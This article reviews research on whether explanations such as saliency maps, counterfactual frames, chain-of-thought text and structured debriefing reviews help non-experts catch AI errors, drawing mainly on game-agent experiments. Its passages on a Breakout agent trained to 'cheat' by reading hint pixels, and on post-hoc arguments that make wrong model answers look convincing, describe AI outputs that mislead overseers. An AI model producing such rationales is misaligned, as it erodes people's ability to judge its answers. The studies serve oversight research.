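# Do explanations help non-experts catch AI errors, and do results from games carry over to medicine and finance?

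## What does it mean for a non-expert to catch an AI system's error?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. In this field, an explanation is anything a person sees besides the output that is supposed to show how or why the system produced it. It may be a coloured patch on an X-ray, a list of reasons for a refused loan or a page of step-by-step reasoning. Developers want explanations so that they can repair their systems, and regulators want them for accountability. For everyone else, much of the appeal is that a person who sees the explanation might notice when the system is wrong. Most of the people who would need to notice these errors have never studied AI.

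In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) describe an AI player that chose its moves in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2 by predicting what could happen next. A diagram let people inspect the predictions. One prediction gave the opponent two troops called immortals in the next round, but the opponent had only one building that makes immortals, and each building makes one per round. Anyone who knows the rules can see that the prediction is impossible, even if they don't know how the AI player works.

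Two hypothetical cases differ from this one. In the first, an AI system marks a chest X-ray as clear although a small tumour lies behind the heart, and the screen highlights the area that most affected the result. A radiologist may check behind the heart anyway, but the patient sees the same screen and has nothing to compare it with. In the second, a bank's AI system refuses a loan and gives low income as the main reason, because the income on file leaves out the applicant's second job. The applicant knows about that job and the loan officer doesn't, but neither has a rule that makes the refusal clearly impossible.

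### Two kinds of non-expert

An AI non-expert has no training in AI but may know the task very well, whereas a domain novice lacks knowledge of the task. The radiologist is an AI non-expert but not a domain novice, while the patient is usually both. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that the label "end user" covers both doctors and patients, who need different things from the same medical tool. They divide knowledge into formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill in applying it) and personal (lived experience), and ask whether each concerns machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider surroundings. In this scheme, the loan applicant is a novice in lending who has one piece of personal knowledge that the bank lacks. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also separates knowledge of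 AI from knowledge of the domain.

Studies that mix experts and novices can mislead, because an explanation may help one group and hurt the other. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that experts in a task tend to reject good advice from an AI system (underreliance), while novices tend to accept bad advice (overreliance). An explanation that makes everyone more likely to agree with the AI would then correct some of the experts' mistakes but add to the novices', and average accuracy might barely change.

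In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On problems whose solution participants said they already knew, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the model's reasoning. On problems participants said they could not solve, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. These numbers are rough, because each group had only 25 people and was split again by familiarity. When the results are pooled, accuracy rises from 53.8% to 60.4% with the reasoning, which hides the possible decline on familiar problems.

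The StarCraft participants had all played such games for at least ten hours, and Khanna and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI. The participants were therefore non-experts in AI but not novices in the domain. If they can catch an AI's errors, that gives some reason to hope that radiologists can too, but very little reason to hope that patients can.

### Fitness for use, faults and single outputs

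People use "finding errors" to describe several different tasks. A hospital considering buying an X-ray system has to judge whether it is good enough to use. An engineer repairing the system has to locate the fault. A doctor seeing one patient has to accept or reject one reading. Dodge's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, separates the acceptance test (whether to use a particular system) from ranking several systems and from fault localization. It also points out that a user may need to know in which situations a system performs well enough.

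Software engineers distinguish a failure, which is incorrect behaviour that a user can see, from a fault, which is the underlying defect that causes it. Khanna and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, defining a failure as a decision that a knowledgeable user finds inadequate and a fault, or bug, as erroneous reasoning by the system, which the explanation ideally reveals. The impossible immortals are evidence of a fault, but the move that the AI player then made may have been good, since a system can reach a sound decision by a lucky guess. Conversely, the loan applicant can recognise a failure without knowing whether the bank's model, its database or a clerk's typing caused it.

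So skill at one of these jobs does not guarantee skill at another. After finding a fault, a person still has to work out whether it affected the case at hand. And a person who rejects one bad reading learns almost nothing about how often the system is wrong, which the hospital's buyer needs to know.

Researchers must know where the faults are to score people at locating them, so they often plant them, which here means building in, exaggerating or selecting faults. Khanna and colleagues collected ten bugs that had arisen naturally in their AI player and exaggerated those whose effects were too small to notice easily. Dodge instead added random noise to a neural network's weights, an approach modeled on a software practice in which engineers make random changes to source code and count how many the tests catch.

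### Forms of explanation

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that most affected the output. A feature list names the inputs that counted for or against a decision, such as income, account age and missed payments, often with a weight for each. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the system would have acted differently, such as the same application with a higher income. A search tree, the form used in the StarCraft study, shows the moves a system considered, the replies it predicted and the value it gave each result. A video summary collects short clips of a game-playing system's most important moments. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a language model writes before or with its answer.

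These forms differ in faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the output. The StarCraft tree showed part of the search that the AI player used to choose its moves, covering five of the twenty actions it had examined. One type of explanation in the study by Palod and colleagues was at the opposite extreme, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote arguments for answers that R1 had already given. These arguments cannot show how R1 reached its answers, however reasonable they sound. They may still help a reader who can check one of their claims against something known, while even a faithful explanation is of little use to a reader who cannot tell a bad step from a good one.

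### Hits, false alarms and d′

A person who rejects every AI output catches every error, so counting caught errors is not enough. Psychologists had already faced this problem in tests of hearing and memory, and they used signal detection theory to address it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory with worked formulae. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI.

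Applied to AI errors, the hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person reports as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the person also reports as wrong. The theory supposes that every output leaves an impression of how suspicious it looks, that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, and that the person reports whatever passes some threshold. Two separate things then determine the reports: how far apart wrong and sound outputs look, and where the threshold lies. The distance is called sensitivity, or d′:

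d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 69% becomes 0.5 and about 93% becomes 1.5. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85% give a d′ of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.00. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two apart.

A hypothetical clerk checks two comparable batches of 200 loan decisions made by an AI system, and half the decisions in each batch are wrong. She sees only the decisions for one batch, but also gets explanations for the other.

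| | Decision only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions she reports, of 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Sound decisions she reports, of 100 | 7 | 31 |
| z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | −0.5 − (−1.5) | 0.5 − (−0.5) |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of all 200 judged correctly | 62% | 69% |

She catches more than twice as many errors, and even her overall accuracy goes up, but she is no better at telling a wrong decision from a sound one. The explanations have only made her more suspicious, and a supervisor could have had the same effect by telling her to be stricter.

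The value of the extra suspicion depends on the base rate, meaning how often the system is wrong in the cases she sees. Suppose it errs in 100 of 2,000 decisions. Moving from the first threshold to the second would still raise the number of errors she catches from 31 to 69, but it would also raise her false alarms from 133 to 589 and lower her accuracy from about 90% to 69%. Experiments commonly make half of the outputs wrong, as Palod and colleagues did, so a shift that looks like progress in an experiment could do harm in a bank whose system is rarely wrong.

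Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five language models audited restaurant recommendations. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors with or without such an account. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two more advanced models barely changed. People may well react differently from these models.

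Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some had recommendations from GPT-4, some had recommendations with explanations, and a control group had no AI help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. The recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people required before they said yes, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendations came with explanations. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold for saying yes was no different. A hit in this experiment meant correctly spotting a theme, not catching an AI error, so the results bear only indirectly on error detection.

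The formula separates sensitivity from suspicion cleanly only if the impressions left by wrong and by sound outputs both follow normal curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm this. It also requires a known number of sound items, which does not exist when a person can report a fault by clicking anywhere in a diagram. In those cases researchers use recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of the real faults that the person reports, and precision is the share of the person's reports that are real faults. If a system has ten faults and someone reports four problems, two of which are real, their recall is 20% and their precision is 50%.

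### Ratings and comparison groups

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, how satisfied they are with an explanation or how confident they feel. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) sum up the assumption behind such ratings: "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do." But we can't tell whether a trust rating is correct until someone establishes how much trust the system deserves. Detecting errors means treating wrong outputs differently from sound ones, and a general feeling about the system does not show whether a person does this. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about relying on such ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

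People can rate an explanation as helpful without judging AI answers any better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation affected how useful people found it but had no detectable effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. Palod and colleagues found that participants rated the one-sided arguments written after the fact as helpful 83.0% of the time, against 56.5% for R1's own reasoning, but judged answers slightly less accurately with them (58.3% against 60.4%). Ratings can also be inconsistent with one another. Lay users in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reported a strong understanding of the explanations but showed no significant rise in trust.

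A study of explanations also needs a group that sees none. Palod and colleagues report that people who read R1's reasoning accepted 54.0% of its wrong answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. Without the second group, the 54.0% could be mistaken for evidence that the reasoning misled people. Acceptance of correct answers was 75.0% with the reasoning and 60.4% without it. Using the formula above, d′ is about 0.57 with the reasoning and about 0.16 without it. Both values are low and the groups were small, but the reasoning may have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

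Testing the same people before and after they see explanations doesn't reliably show whether the explanations helped, since people also improve with practice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group had a higher d′ in the second half. A study also needs a control group that sees no explanation. Khanna and colleagues compared people who followed a structured review procedure, adapted from US Army debriefings, with people who did not. Both groups saw the same full explanation of the AI player's reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of the procedure but not that of the explanation.

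## Can people tell a flawed game agent from a sound one?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and reward to choose actions in sequence, and researchers often train such agents on old video games. Games suit experiments on explanations because people can learn the rules in minutes and researchers can damage an agent on purpose, then ask people to find it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment with Space Invaders, in which the player steers a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. Before seeing any explanation, 17 of 30 people picked out the damaged agent, and afterwards 27 did. Another 30 people saw a different kind of explanation, which did not help them.

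### How a counterfactual frame is made

The explanation that worked was a counterfactual picture of the game. If the agent moved left and fired, for example, the picture might show how the screen would have to change for it to move right.

The agent is a neural network that converts the last four frames of the game into a list of 256 numbers, its internal state, and then converts those numbers into a probability for each possible action. Olson and colleagues trained several more networks to work with it, and together these produce a counterfactual frame in three steps.

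1. Encode the frame. One network compresses the agent's internal state into a point in a space of 128 dimensions (a latent space), where nearby points stand for similar internal states. A second network separately summarises the picture in 16 numbers. During training, a third network tries to guess the agent's action from this summary while the second learns to make the guess fail, so the summary should keep only the parts of the picture that reveal nothing about the action.
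2. Move through the latent space. The program picks another action and searches for a point close to the starting one at which the agent would probably choose that action.
3. Decode the result. The new point yields new action probabilities, and a generator network draws a complete frame from these probabilities and the 16-number summary.

The search in the second step makes the following quantity as small as it can:

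‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(w))

Here w₀ is the starting point, w is the new point and p(w) is the probability of the new action at w. The first term grows with the distance from the start, while the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The search finds a compromise between a small change and a likely switch, so it may miss the ideal result, which is the nearest point where the agent switches to the new action. The third step also doesn't check that the agent would act differently if it saw the finished picture.

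People in the experiment saw the original frame, the redrawn frame and a third picture with the differences marked in blue.

### The Space Invaders experiment

None of the 60 participants were experts in machine learning. About half were undergraduates and the rest came from the local community. They played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent playing one full game. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked which agent it was and what it could not detect: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

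The correct answer was the ship. Olson and colleagues had masked the part of the screen that shows the ship, so the damaged agent played without seeing its own position. It needed 160 million training steps instead of 50 million, but it reached nearly the same average score as the normal agent.

Participants then worked through 20 explanations, ten for each agent in mixed order, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. After they had finished, the program revealed which explanations belonged to which agent and showed each participant a chart tallying their own ticks. They then answered the two original questions again.

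Half of them had seen generated frames, and the other half had seen nearest-neighbour frames, which are real frames from a store of 25 million. For each situation, the program retrieved the stored frame in which the agent's internal state was most similar but its action was different.

| Which agent has the malfunction? | Correct | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generated frames | 17 | 10 | 3 |
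| After generated frames | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Before nearest-neighbour frames | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| After nearest-neighbour frames | 14 | 9 | 7 |

Of the people who saw generated frames, 60% also named the exact flaw, compared with 17% of those who saw nearest-neighbour frames. Random guessing would get both the agent and the object right 12.5% of the time.

The nearest-neighbour frames always looked real but were often very different from the situation they were meant to explain. Some had many more aliens, and some came from a game that had just restarted. In the generated frames for the damaged agent, the ship never moved, which was the one clue that mattered. Some of the nearest-neighbour frames for that agent hid this clue because the ship had moved. All 60 participants still reported finding the explanations useful, including the group that had become less accurate.

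### How far to trust the counts

The counts in Olson and colleagues' study are a better guide than the significance tests, which contradict each other. The researchers first report that both kinds of explanation significantly improved people's ability to find the damaged agent (p = 0.0011 and 0.0009). Later, they give p = 10⁻⁹ for the generated frames and describe a fall from 63% to 47% correct for the nearest-neighbour frames (p = 0.1432), and their table shows a fall too. The test they name, Pearson's chi-square, is also designed for separate groups of people, but in this study the same people answered twice.

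The larger problem is that no group answered a second time without seeing explanations. Before answering again, people had spent 10 to 15 minutes thinking about what each agent could see, and they were shown a chart of their own conclusions. One person who had seen generated frames wrote that the chart influenced their decision the most, and one from the other group wrote that it influenced theirs heavily. Some of the rise from 17 to 27 could therefore come from the extra thought and the chart.

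The nearest-neighbour group partly makes up for the missing control. It had the same practice, the same kind of chart and a similar starting score, but finished with 14 correct answers, against 27 in the group shown generated frames. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the gap of 13 people may overstate how much the generated frames helped, since the poor frames may have made the nearest-neighbour group do worse than it would have with no frames. Most of the change in that group was towards "can't tell", while the number of wrong answers stayed at nine.

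Exactly one agent was damaged and people had to choose between the two, so they could not score better just by becoming more suspicious, as the loan clerk in the earlier example did. But everyone knew there was a fault to find, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed it without being told.

The study also tested only one fault, which the researchers chose after rejecting others. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the visible half, and viewers noticed. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers, which was also easy to spot. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were, and the researchers could not train a competent agent that did not see the aliens. That left hiding the ship, a fault that people could not easily see in the agent's play but that showed up clearly in the redrawn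 frames. Choosing such a fault makes sense for an experiment that needs room for improvement, but it means that the 90% figure does not estimate how often people would find faults in general.

The researchers also adjusted the generator for the damaged agent. One setting controls how strongly training removes information about the action from the 16-number summary, and higher values change the redrawn frame more visibly. They used 50 for most agents but 100 for the damaged one, so that its frames would differ clearly from the originals. Someone checking an unfamiliar agent could raise the setting whenever the frames barely changed, but the researchers already knew which agent was damaged when they chose the value.

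### Frames that fail to change the action

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested how often generated frames led the same two Space Invaders agents to choose the intended action. Frames made with Olson and colleagues' method succeeded in 18% of cases for the normal agent and 17% for the damaged one. Huber and colleagues' own method, which trains a generator directly on groups of frames sorted by the agent's action, reached 70% and 53%. The test was somewhat artificial for both methods because the agents normally receive four successive frames, but here they received four copies of one, which removes all information about movement.

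So most of the pictures that helped people find the damaged agent were false as counterfactuals, because they would not have changed the agent's action. Huber and colleagues, who include Olson, suggest that the pictures helped anyway because the method is good at separating what matters to the agent's action from what doesn't, and it leaves irrelevant objects where they were. The ship is irrelevant to an agent that cannot see it, so a person who looks at ten such pictures and notices that the ship never moves can find the fault. This works for an object the agent cannot see, but the pictures could badly mislead a person who wanted to know why the agent fired at a particular moment.

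### Saliency maps and agents that are right for the wrong reasons

An earlier experiment studied almost the reverse fault, an agent that relied on something it should have ignored. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert agent's moves and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. One agent's hints encoded the expert's most likely next action, so it could play well by reading them. A control agent's hints were random, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

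They then made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's action scores changed. The saliency of a patch is ½‖u − u′‖², where u is the list of scores for the original frame and u′ is the list for the blurred one. The map highlights patches with high saliency.

Thirty-one students watched both agents play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. On video alone, 35.5% (11 students) correctly judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that read the hints. When saliency maps were added to the same videos, 58.1% (18 students) chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the hint reader. This study had no separate group without explanations either, and every student saw the plain videos first. Unlike Olson and colleagues' study, it also had no group with a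 second kind of explanation, so it is harder to rule out that the students improved through practice. But once they saw the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information, which they are unlikely to have learned from watching the plain video again.

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to interpret agents without planted faults. In Breakout, the map highlighted a section of the wall while the agent was drilling a tunnel through it, which they took as a sign that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If the highlighting means that an agent has learned to recognise a tunnel, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways and, in another test, mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle.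 The highlighting around the tunnel changed in strength and pattern, so it depended at least partly on the tunnel's position on the screen.

Their second example came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the score display. The researchers changed the displayed score during play, sometimes to zero and sometimes to random numbers. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, but the maps highlighted the display about as much as before. The highlighting therefore revealed little about how the agent's play depended on the score. In a survey, they found 11 papers that made 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. The papers backed only three of the claims with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot establish causes.

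Atrey and colleagues had no human participants, so their work does not contradict the students' improvement, but it does limit what we can conclude from it. Greydanus and colleagues knew the students who picked out the hint pixels were right because they had trained the agent to rely on those pixels. Someone who sees a similar bright patch on an unfamiliar agent's map would have to change that part of the screen and see how the agent responds before drawing the same conclusion.

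### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

An agent can also see everything and still pursue the wrong goal. To study this, Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. One got the usual game rewards, where eating blue ghosts earns the most. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it survived. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked the object that mattered most to it. They could score up to three points across the agents.

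This study did have a control group, whose 30 members saw the same moments without counterfactual frames and scored 0.8 points on average. The 28 people who saw frames made with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw frames made with the new method averaged 1.65. The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 is good evidence that counterfactuals can help people understand an agent, but part of it may come from how participants were excluded. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals. The control group had no counterfactuals to look at, so this rule could not remove careless people from it.

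The better understanding did not lead to better choices. Huber and colleagues asked participants which agent should play on their behalf to score more points or to survive longer, and the three groups' answers did not differ significantly. To answer well, participants also had to know which strategy works in Pacman. The researchers note that an aggressive agent can collect large rewards from blue ghosts, though people often expect the agent that survives longest to score the most. Participants who saw no explanations understood the agents less well than those who saw the older type of frame, but they were more satisfied (3.77 versus 3.20 out of 5).

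*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game: saliency maps, and bars that broke down the agent's predicted rewards by type. Only the people shown both described how the agent worked significantly better than the control group did.

### Video summaries

People could also judge an agent by watching it play, but this takes a long time and most of what they see is routine. A video summary is quicker to watch. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced the standard method for making these summaries, HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It selects situations in which the agent's expected future reward depends most on which action it takes.

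In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio tried other criteria for choosing highlights, including how often a situation occurs and how uncertain the agent is in it. They built agents with known weaknesses for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and asked people to work out what each agent could and couldn't do. Participants went through six scenarios and watched highlights of three players in each. They were warned in the instructions that the questions were about how well a player could play in general, not how it did in the clips. The distinction matters because a collection of narrow escapes may make a competent agent look reckless. The instructions put highlights before the questions in every scenario, so comparing scenarios can show which summaries work better, but not whether a summary is better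 than none.

Other studies of summaries have similar designs. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used randomly sampled moments as the baseline for HIGHLIGHTS. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos by asking people to match each summary to one of three agents. Each person received only one kind of summary. The best choice of moments may also depend on the viewer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people infer the rest of an agent's behaviour differently in different settings, and that summaries can work better when they match how people make these inferences.

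### Four explanations in one game

The studies so far used different games and different faults, which makes their explanations hard to compare. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed 100 people four kinds of explanation for one game, Ms. Pacman. They had trained one agent to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive and a fourth to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

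| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal. Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from the agent that tried to lose, which people could recognise by its minus signs because it was the only one with negative rewards. Saliency maps did worst, with the most common answer wrong for all four goals. People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 23.9% of those 188 were right. Prior knowledge of AI or of the game did not predict how well people did.

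These results look much worse for saliency maps than those from Greydanus and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. A map can show that an agent relies on pixels that have no role in the game, though it is much less useful for telling whether an agent that looks at a ghost is trying to eat it, avoid it or run into it.

Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, and comparing participants with random guessing doesn't show how well they would have done without them. The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour, which participants in the Space Invaders and Breakout experiments watched before they saw any explanation. Watching was not enough in those experiments, because the researchers had chosen faults that hardly showed in play. For Ms. Pacman, Towers and colleagues chose goals that should lead to visibly different behaviour, so a group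 that only watched the agents play might have done at least as well as the group with the best explanation. Even with the video, people gave the right answer only 45 times out of 100 when the agent was trying to lose.

Rachum and colleagues say that no study has yet compared several kinds of explanation on a controlled set of faults. They plan to do so with a language model that has to repair the broken agents. Their proposed faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and an agent that gives too little weight to future rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. If that agent responds to every object on the screen, a picture of what it ignores would not reveal the fault.

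## Can people find where a game agent's reasoning goes wrong?

In the Space Invaders experiment, people chose between two agents and then between four possible flaws. Finding a faulty step in an agent's reasoning is harder, because the fault could be anywhere and there may be several. In the StarCraft experiment, Khanna and colleagues asked people to look for bugs in a diagram of an AI player's predictions. The diagram contained ten. People who searched in their own way earned credit equal to finding 0.8 bugs on average, compared with 2.3 for people who followed a structured review.

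### How the agent chooses its moves

The game, Tug-of-War, has two lanes, and each player has a base in both. It lasts up to 40 rounds. In each round, the players decide which buildings to buy, and every building then produces one troop per round, either a marine, a baneling or an immortal. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. The troops march and fight by themselves. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive the last round, the player with the weakest base loses.

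The agent relies on three learned functions. One rates possible actions, one predicts the state of the game a round later, and one estimates from a given state how the game will end. The agent uses them to build a small search tree:

1. It rates its own available actions and keeps the best 20.
2. It rates the opponent's possible replies and keeps the best 10.
3. For every pairing of an action and a reply, it predicts the state of the game one round later.
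4. It repeats these steps from each predicted state, with fewer actions, to look a second round ahead.
5. It estimates how the game would end from each of the final states and works backwards to its best first action, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the agent.

The last step is a standard method called minimax. The value of a first action a is

value(a) = min over b of max over a′ of min over b′ of V(s″)

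Here b is the opponent's reply, a′ and b′ are the two players' actions in the second round, and V(s″) is the agent's estimated chance of winning from the state that follows.

Participants saw part of this tree, laid out from left to right. It began with a picture of the current board, followed by the agent's action in blue, the opponent's predicted reply in orange and the predicted board one round later. Another pair of actions led to the predicted board after two rounds. Each branch ended with the agent's chance of winning and a set of bars that broke it down. The game can end in eight ways, because any of the four bases could fall or be the weakest after 40 rounds, and the eight probabilities add up to 100%.

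### Ten bugs that break the rules

Half of the bugs were wrong predictions of the next state, such as the two immortals that a single building could not have produced in one round. The other half were wrong estimates of the outcome. In one of these, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine. In the row below, it estimated 0.1% for buying two marines, a nearly identical purchase, because the two players' probabilities had switched places.

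A bug like this may not affect play. The formula assumes that the agent will choose its own best action in the second round, so one estimate that is too low should make no difference when a similar action in the next row is still predicted to win.

The other bugs were similar. In one, a damaged base regained its health, although bases cannot heal. In another, the agent expected to win from a state in which its own base had no health left. Khanna and colleagues found such cases by writing scripts to search for objectively wrong predictions, then checking the results by hand. Because these errors were objective, a participant could catch them by knowing the rules and reading the tree carefully, without any skill in strategy. But software can also find many of these faults without a human reader. The experiment didn't test forecasts that obey every rule and are still wrong.

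In trial runs, people rarely found the natural versions of these bugs, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. For example, they put 19 marines in one square of a predicted board, and an immortal in each of two neighbouring squares of another. They left the tenth bug at its natural size. In that bug, the agent made the same purchases for one lane in three alternatives but expected one marine fewer in one of them. Nobody in the group without the review found it. The researchers saw no pattern linking the size of an exaggeration to people's success, and a single bug can't show whether size matters. But this result and the trial runs both suggest that people would find fewer faults in an unedited tree.

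### The Army's debriefing method

The US Army developed the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. A leader restates the objectives and asks the group what happened, why, and what to do differently next time. Hospitals and fire services later adopted versions of it, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found that such reviews had a moderate benefit overall.

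Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the method for one person assessing an AI agent. The Army's review helps a team to learn from its own performance, but the AI version only helps the reviewer to decide when to rely on the agent. It has seven steps, and steps 3 to 6 are repeated for each decision under review. In the StarCraft experiment, they worked like this:

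1. Define the rules. A researcher spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching participants the game and the diagram.
2. Explain the agent's objective. The same tutorial covered this.
3. Review what was supposed to happen. The game paused, and participants wrote down what they thought the agent would buy.
4. Identify what happened. They watched the round and described what the agent did.
5. Examine why it happened. They wrote down why they thought the agent had made those decisions.
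6. Draw lessons from the decision. They wrote down what they would change about it.
7. Draw lessons from the whole session. The reviewer looks back over all the decisions.

Participants saw the search tree only after answering the questions about a decision. They clicked on anything that looked wrong, and for each problem the review group again said what was wrong, why, and what they would change. They could also label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

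Despite its name, the "non-AAR/AI" comparison group did part of the review. It had the same tutorial, made the same predictions and described what the agent had done. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the questions about causes and changes, the labels and the rule about finishing rows. The full review might show a larger advantage over no procedure at all.

### How many bugs people found

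Khanna and colleagues assigned 33 of their experienced players to the review and 32 to the comparison group by flipping a coin. In a two-hour online session, participants examined two of the agent's decisions, with five bugs in each, and could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each one. They knew from the start that the agent would lose. The researchers asked them to find problems and told them that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

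Each bug was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing what was wrong. Recall was a person's points divided by the maximum of 20. Precision was the same points divided by twice the number of problems the person reported.

| Average per person | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

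Greater suspicion, like that of the loan clerk in the first section, probably doesn't fully explain why the review group reported about twice as many problems. When people only lower their threshold for reporting, their precision usually falls, but the review group's additional reports earned credit worth about 22 bugs per 100 reports, compared with about 13 per 100 for the comparison group. The evidence is strong for higher recall (p < 0.0001) but weak for higher precision (p = 0.046), and the difference in precision was not significant for either type of bug alone.

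Recall was higher with the review for both types of bug, although the published list seems to mislabel the type of two of the ten bugs. The paper overstates the effect when it reports that people using the review were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug. The figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, and odds are the number of people who found a bug divided by the number who didn't. If 10% of people found a bug without the review, an odds ratio of 5.9 would mean that about 40% found it with the review, making them about four times as likely to find it.

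Part of the gain may come from extra time, because the review group spent significantly longer on both decisions. Everyone had the same limits, so the comparison group could have continued but chose to stop earlier. The review may work partly by keeping people at the task. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, but 14 of the 65 participants did not complete that questionnaire.

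Even with the review, people missed about three-quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports earned no credit. The scoring somewhat understates their precision. A second report of the same bug earned no credit but still counted as a report. Participants in the review group also used labels such as "no issues" 70 times for places they had decided were fine, and these may have counted against them. People could report anything they considered a problem, but the researchers gave credit only for the ten bugs on their list, so a sensible complaint about the agent's strategy would have lowered a person's precision.

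The experiment had no group without the tree, but this matters less than in most studies because the bugs were in the agent's predictions, which never appear on the game board. People who only watched the game could not have found them. The tree made the bugs possible to find, but people who had it without the full review had a recall of only 8%. The experiment also leaves open whether people who find such bugs make better decisions about when to let the agent play. In the first trial of the method, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues asked participants whether they would let the agent make the game decisions for them, but the later experiment did not.

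The labels suggest how people caught bugs. Those who did better tended to use labels about counting, the game or the AI's predictions, with correlations of around 0.5. One person noticed that the board showed only six marines when there should have been nine. Another saw a base's health go from low to full. Both were comparing numbers in the tree that should have agreed. It's unclear whether labelling helped them do this, since careful people may simply write better labels.

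### Why better explanations were not enough

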